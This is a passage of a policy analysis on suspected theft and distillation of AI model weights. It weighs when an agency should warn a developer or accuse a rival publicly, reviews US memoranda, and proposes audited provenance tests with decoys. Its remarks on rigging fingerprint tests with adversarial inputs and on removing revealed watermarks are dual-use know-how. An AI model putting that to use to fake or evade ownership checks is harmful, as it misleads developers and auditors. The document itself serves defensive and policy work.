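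The account records are also evidence about whether Moonshot secretly has a copy of Claude, which comparing the files can't detect. If Moonshot had a working copy, it could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, without using resellers or having accounts closed. It could also read the model's private reasoning directly instead of coaxing it out of Anthropic's service. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Moonshot would run a campaign like the one Anthropic described if it had no copy, and a 20% chance if it had one, perhaps because it wanted answers from a newer model. Evidence of the campaign would then lower a 5% probability of secret possession to a little under 2%.

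That reasoning applies only to Moonshot and the Claude models it was querying at the time. A Chinese intelligence service might hold a copy of Claude without telling Moonshot, in which case the company would have needed the accounts just as much.

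## When the evidence justifies warning the developer or the public

Suppose an intelligence agency suspects that Harrow holds Northfield's weights. It can warn Northfield privately, accuse Harrow publicly, do both or keep quiet. A private warning needs much less evidence than a public accusation because it does less harm if it is wrong.

### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that the theft is real. The agency also has to estimate three values on a common scale:

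- **B**, the benefit of acting if the theft is real
- **C**, the cost of a false alarm
- **S**, the cost of exposing the source

If the agency acts, it gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It loses S in both cases. Acting is better than keeping quiet if

pB − (1 − p)C − S > 0.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + C) > C + S, so the agency should act if

p > (C + S) / (B + C).

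For a private warning, the agency might set B at 100, because Northfield could stop the leak before it loses its next model. A false alarm would waste some of the security team's time (C = 5), and any warning would reveal the source's report to a few more people (S = 10). The threshold is 15/105, or about 14%.

For a public accusation, B might be only 40, because a private warning would already have achieved much of what can be achieved. Wrongly accusing Harrow would be serious (C = 60), and Harrow would read the statement and look for the source (S = 30). The threshold is therefore (60 + 30)/(40 + 60), or 90%. The three weak pieces of evidence in the earlier worked example together made theft 17% likely, which would justify telling Northfield but is far too low to justify an accusation.

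All these values are invented, and changing them can change the thresholds a lot. If the theft happened two years ago and the model is now obsolete, B for the private warning might fall to 20, which raises the threshold to 60%. If only four people at Harrow could have known what the source reported, S might be 60, and the threshold would be 62%. For the public accusation, the threshold falls from 90% to 60% if Northfield can make the case with a test that anyone can repeat, without mentioning the source, or to 35% if the stolen model is so dangerous that B is 200. If S is larger than B, the threshold is above 100%, so the agency should keep quiet even if it is certain.

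The rule simplifies in two ways. First, it counts the full harm of exposing the source even when there was no theft, though losing a source who made up his story matters little. If exposing the source does harm only when the theft is real, the threshold becomes C / (B + C − S), which is about 5% for the private warning and 86% for the public accusation. Second, the rule compares acting now with never acting. An agency that expects the result of a good test next month should usually wait before accusing anyone, because it can't take an accusation back.

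### The argument for an early private warning

The argument that the agency should warn Northfield long before it has proof depends on four premises.

*Northfield can search places that nobody else can.* It can look for large transfers, check which employees opened the weights file, and ask its cloud companies and suppliers to run similar checks. A skilled state intelligence service may have left no trace, but Northfield can still change its passwords and move its next model somewhere safer.

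*Northfield has the information required for the best tests.* An agency with a few thousand numbers from a file at Harrow cannot tell whether they match Northfield's weights unless Northfield compares them. Northfield also has the order of its training data and the secret phrases for any planted marks. The agency could run some weaker tests alone, such as comparing the two public models' wrong answers, but those are the tests distillation is most likely to confound.

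*Delay is expensive.* A technician who sold one model can sell the next, and companies routinely delete old logs.

The weakest premise is that a false alarm does little harm. A search for a leak can easily become a search for a culprit. The W88 investigation, for example, settled on Wen Ho Lee before anyone had established where the information came from. The harm stays small only if the warning leads Northfield to examine its systems before investigating its staff.

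If the premises are true, an agency that waits for proof may never get it, because Northfield can't produce the proof until somebody tells it to look.

One of three serious objections is that **the thief may have someone inside Northfield**, who would learn of the warning and tell Harrow. Developers take this risk seriously. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff, and that it warns in its securities filing that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. But the agency doesn't have to tell the whole company. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former director of the NSA. Warning one or two people with that kind of background is much safer than sending a memo to the security department, though a smaller developer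 may not employ anyone like them.

Another objection is that **a warning vague enough to protect the source may be useless**. "A foreign company may have your weights" tells Northfield little that it didn't already suspect. "Someone copied them from your Ohio backup site on March 9" would help much more but could identify the source. The agency can often compromise by asking Northfield to check transfers from all its backup sites in the first half of the year. That would save Northfield a lot of searching without revealing how much the source knew.

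The third is that **repeated false alarms make people stop listening**. With a threshold of 14%, about six in seven warnings that barely reach it will be false. The threshold is also easy to reach. In the earlier example, the prior probability of possession was 10%, counting hidden copies, so a report would reach the threshold if it were only 1.5 times as likely after a theft as without one. By the sixth warning, Northfield's security team might spend only an afternoon on a search that needs a month.

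The agency should therefore count the damage to future warnings as part of C. If that raises C from 5 to 25, the threshold doubles to 28%. The agency can also state a probability in each warning, so that Northfield checks its largest transfers at 15% and opens a full investigation only at 50%. Northfield could then track whether the agency's 15% warnings prove correct about 15% of the time, although it would never learn the truth about some of them.

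### What the US government has promised

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum commits the government to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate their defenses, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

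All four commitments concern distillation, and none mentions stolen weights. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the promise to share information, which covers "attempts by foreign actors to conduct unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation," including who was involved and how they did it. If an agency learned that Harrow was distilling Northfield's model, NSTM-4 would support telling Northfield. It includes no commitment to tell Northfield that Harrow had the whole file, even though that would be much worse for Northfield.

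Critics have mostly complained that the memorandum will not deter anyone. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls the commitments reasonable but compares them to the ineffective measures the United States used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, asks for specific ways to hold the attackers accountable. These criticisms of the plan as a deterrent are fair, but sharing information can help a victim protect itself even if it doesn't discourage the thief.

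A second memorandum, issued in June, comes closer to covering stolen weights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives several officials, including the director of the NSA, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks." The word "including" implies that the partnerships can address other threats, and Government Executive (2026) took the memorandum to cover theft of models as well as copying. The partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence" and help with vetting employees.

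The same memorandum directs the director of national intelligence to make foreign AI a collection priority, so American agencies should become more likely to hear about a stolen copy at a company like Harrow. But the word "may" leaves the agencies free to say nothing, and the memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so Northfield could not demand a warning.

Northfield may also need to warn its competitors. If a thief got in through a supplier, that supplier probably serves other developers. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that American developers were sharing little information even about distillation, because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. In 2014, federal agencies removed a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information by announcing that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing, and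 Congress put that into law the next year.

IAPS's *AI Integrity* proposes a center where developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Such a center would help with a suspected theft, because the agency has the intelligence report, Northfield has the test results, and neither can combine the two alone. Toner also recommended sharing threat intelligence because, unlike measures aimed only at distillation, it helps against other kinds of theft.

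### How to test a suspect model jointly

Northfield would be a poor judge of its own test. It has an interest in the result, and some tests are easy to rig.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest accuser could make an independently trained image classifier look stolen. Normally, an accuser picks pictures that its own model gets wrong in an unusual way and shows that the suspect model makes the same mistakes. A dishonest accuser can slightly alter the pictures until almost any model trained for the same job would make those mistakes. The researchers used this method to claim ownership of the model behind Rekognition, a commercial Amazon service that analyzes faces. Rekognition gave the expected wrong answer on about 68% of the altered pictures, so a judge using a cutoff halfway between the scores of independent and copied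 models would have declared it stolen. Preparing the pictures took about nine minutes of computing, not counting the training of two helper models.

*FIT-Print* (2025) likewise found that existing fingerprinting methods were vulnerable to false claims. Neither study tested a large language model, but a test based on shared wrong answers has the same weakness. Northfield could choose questions that most strong models get wrong in the same way. Giving an auditor a sealed, dated copy of the questions would not prevent this, because the trick works even on models that don't exist yet. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge try the questions on several independent models and reject the claim if those look stolen too. Alternatively, the judge can write the questions.

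A joint procedure could divide the work as follows:

1. **Before any dispute,** Northfield gives an outside auditor a sealed record of its training order and planted marks. The auditor chooses the secret phrases and the answers to them.
2. **The government obtains material from the suspect model.** This might be an account on Harrow's service, some intercepted text or a sample of the weights.
3. **The auditor mixes it with decoys,** meaning the same kind of material from other models, and gives each item a number. Some decoys come from models that the auditor has deliberately distilled from Northfield's.
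4. **Northfield runs its tests** without knowing which item came from Harrow, using a cutoff that it has fixed in advance.
5. **The auditor checks the results** against the sealed record and repeats the calculations.
6. **The government combines the result with its intelligence reports,** which neither Northfield nor the auditor needs to see.

The decoys protect Harrow from wishful thinking at Northfield, and they protect the source, because Northfield doesn't need to know which company the government suspects. They also show how often the test wrongly flags a distilled model, though a good estimate takes many decoys. If the test flags none of 10 distilled models, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at that rate, 10 models would all pass about 5% of the time). In the earlier worked example, a false alarm rate of 26% would mean that a positive result makes theft only about 41% likely.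 If the test flags none of 100, the rate is probably below 3%, and a positive result would make theft at least 86% likely.

Training 100 full-size models on Northfield's answers would be expensive. The auditor could use smaller models, but then someone would have to show that the rate is similar for large ones.

The training-order test is particularly easy for an auditor to check. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a version that needs no formula, in which the auditor shuffles the list of training positions at random 999 times and recalculates the correlation with Harrow's model each time. If the real order gives a stronger correlation than every shuffled one, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The sealed record is essential because without it Northfield could look at Harrow's model first and invent an order to fit.

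Northfield will not want to hand its weights to an auditor. Toner describes a common solution to this kind of problem, in which the auditor works inside the company's facilities under a nondisclosure agreement. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a mathematical solution, a zero-knowledge proof. Northfield would calculate a fingerprint from its weights and publish a proof that it had done so correctly, which anyone could check without seeing the weights. This would stop Northfield from making up a fingerprint, but would not show how often unrelated or distilled models have similar ones.

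Testing for a planted mark reveals it to Harrow, and *iSeal* (2025) warns that a thief can share the prompt and its answer with others, who can then train their copies to stop giving that answer. Northfield should therefore begin with tests that need only text the government already has.

All of this takes time, and if the government's only evidence of a hidden copy is an engineer's description of a server, there may be nothing useful to test.

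### Whether to tell the public

People outside Northfield may be in more danger than Northfield itself. Harrow can remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it to attack hospitals, banks or power companies, whose security teams can't prepare for a threat they don't know about. If only Northfield and the government know, the people at risk depend on two organizations with reasons to keep quiet. To warn others, Northfield would have to admit its security failed, and the government might have to admit it saw the theft coming. Customers, investors and legislators who never learn of a theft also can't ask whether Northfield should have guarded its weights better, or whether it should be building an even more dangerous model. Toner told the senators that intellectual property concerns "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information that would help the public understand the risks of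 AI.

Publicity might also discourage the next theft. Just Security argues that private defenses alone will not change the incentives of Chinese developers, because they gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing by it. The same reasoning applies to stealing weights, and a secret warning imposes no penalty on Harrow.

The first argument against a warning is that Harrow may be innocent. It could lose customers, investors and access to chips because of evidence it is not allowed to see, and it could hardly prove that it has no hidden copy. An agency that requires 90% certainty before each accusation will still be wrong up to one time in ten. Engineers who had worked at both companies would also come under suspicion, as would people who merely shared a nationality with the supposed thief.

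An accusation can also start a dispute between governments. NSTM-4 appeared three weeks before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents (The Next Web), and Axios noted that the accusation could complicate the trip. The State Department sent Beijing a formal protest, and the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander." In September, after the agencies had named six companies, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). These disputes were about distillation, which American developers treat as a breach of their terms of service. Accusing a Chinese company of holding stolen weights would mean alleging theft, and perhaps state espionage, so the reaction would probably be stronger.

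The government may also lose its source, which is why it kept Venona secret for decades. A warning may also teach Harrow how to avoid the next test. For example, according to Security Affairs, the September advisory advises developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, so that they don't adapt. But the advisory is public, so the companies it names can read it. eSecurity Planet reports that some were already checking whether developers had altered the answers.

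How much a rival can learn from publicity depends on the test. Northfield could not safely publish a list of secret questions, but it could safely publish the method and result of the training-order test, which Kuditipudi and colleagues designed to work without secrecy.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the government warns the public without accusing anyone. It could announce that someone may have stolen the weights of an advanced model and describe the attacks that the model could help with. Hospitals and banks can prepare without knowing who the thief is. If B is 30, C is 15 and S is 10, the threshold is about 56%, compared with 90% for naming Harrow. C is not zero because journalists would try to guess the company.

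The government could be held accountable without publicity by briefing a congressional committee in secret. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further by requiring a report to Congress and a public list of companies that had extracted capabilities from American models. Just Security says that trade restrictions and sanctions often rest on classified evidence that the public never sees, and that the report and list would open part of this work to scrutiny. For a suspected theft of weights, a secret briefing seems the better first step. A public list is reasonable for companies that an outside party has tested, but not for a company named only by a single informant.

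### Who gains from an accusation

People who make an accusation may benefit even if it is false. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist "to protect investment in American frontier AI models." American developers would gain if a cheap competitor lost access to customers or chips. An accusation would also give officials who want stricter controls an argument for them.

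Accusations are weaker evidence when the accuser wants protection, as with Kratsios's claims about Moonshot. They may still be true, since real victims want protection too.

If Northfield says that Harrow has its weights, it also admits that it failed to protect its most valuable file, which could frighten investors and lead to lawsuits, whereas accusing Harrow of distillation only makes Northfield look like the victim of a cheat. Northfield would therefore be more tempted to invent distillation than theft, so its claim of theft deserves somewhat more belief. It also has a reason to describe a real theft as distillation or not to report it. Intelligence agencies have mixed motives too, since exposing a theft shows that their work is valuable but may lose them the source.

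The people who gain from an accusation should therefore not be the only ones who decide whether the evidence is good enough. The auditor in the joint procedure provides one check. A simpler check is for Northfield and the agency to write down in advance what result would count as evidence *against* a theft. If they cannot think of any, the test is unlikely to persuade people who don't already agree with them.

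### What different evidence could justify

The table applies the two thresholds, 14% and 90%, to evidence from the earlier examples. Except in the row for the detailed report, the percentages cover only stolen weights in Harrow's product and would be higher if they included hidden copies.

| Evidence | Probability of theft | Warn Northfield? | Accuse Harrow publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong name or a similar style | 4% | No | No |
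| A capability jump | 5% | No | No |
| An ambiguous intelligence report | 9% | Not usually | No |
| An ambiguous report, a jump and a similar style | 17% | Yes, but only just | No |
| A positive provenance test | 11–65% | Usually | No |
| A detailed report from a well-placed source | 48–85% | Yes | No |
| A positive test, an ambiguous report, a jump and a similar style | 37–95% | Yes | Only if the test rarely flags distilled models |
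| A planted mark, checked by an auditor | Very high | Yes | Yes, if the secret phrase had not leaked |
| A match with weights that Harrow published, checked by an auditor | Nearly certain | Yes | Yes |

The lower figures for the provenance test apply if it flags 30% of distilled models, and the higher figures apply if it flags 1%. The lower figure for the detailed report applies if there is a 1% chance that somebody planted it.

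The ambiguous report, the jump and the similar style together meet the threshold for a private warning, though none of them does alone. An agency that judged each item separately and discarded the weak ones would never warn Northfield. The first two rows may still justify a different warning, that Harrow is probably distilling Northfield's model, which would lead to a search of customer accounts.

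The case for warning Northfield and the case for warning the public differ most when the evidence is the engineer's detailed report. That report could raise the probability of theft to 85%, which is ample reason to tell Northfield, but publishing it would endanger the engineer and still leave a substantial chance of accusing an innocent company. Tests that outsiders can check without knowing who the source was could best support a public accusation. If an informant supplied a sample of weights that matched Northfield's, that would not be enough to name Harrow, because the sample could have come from somewhere else.
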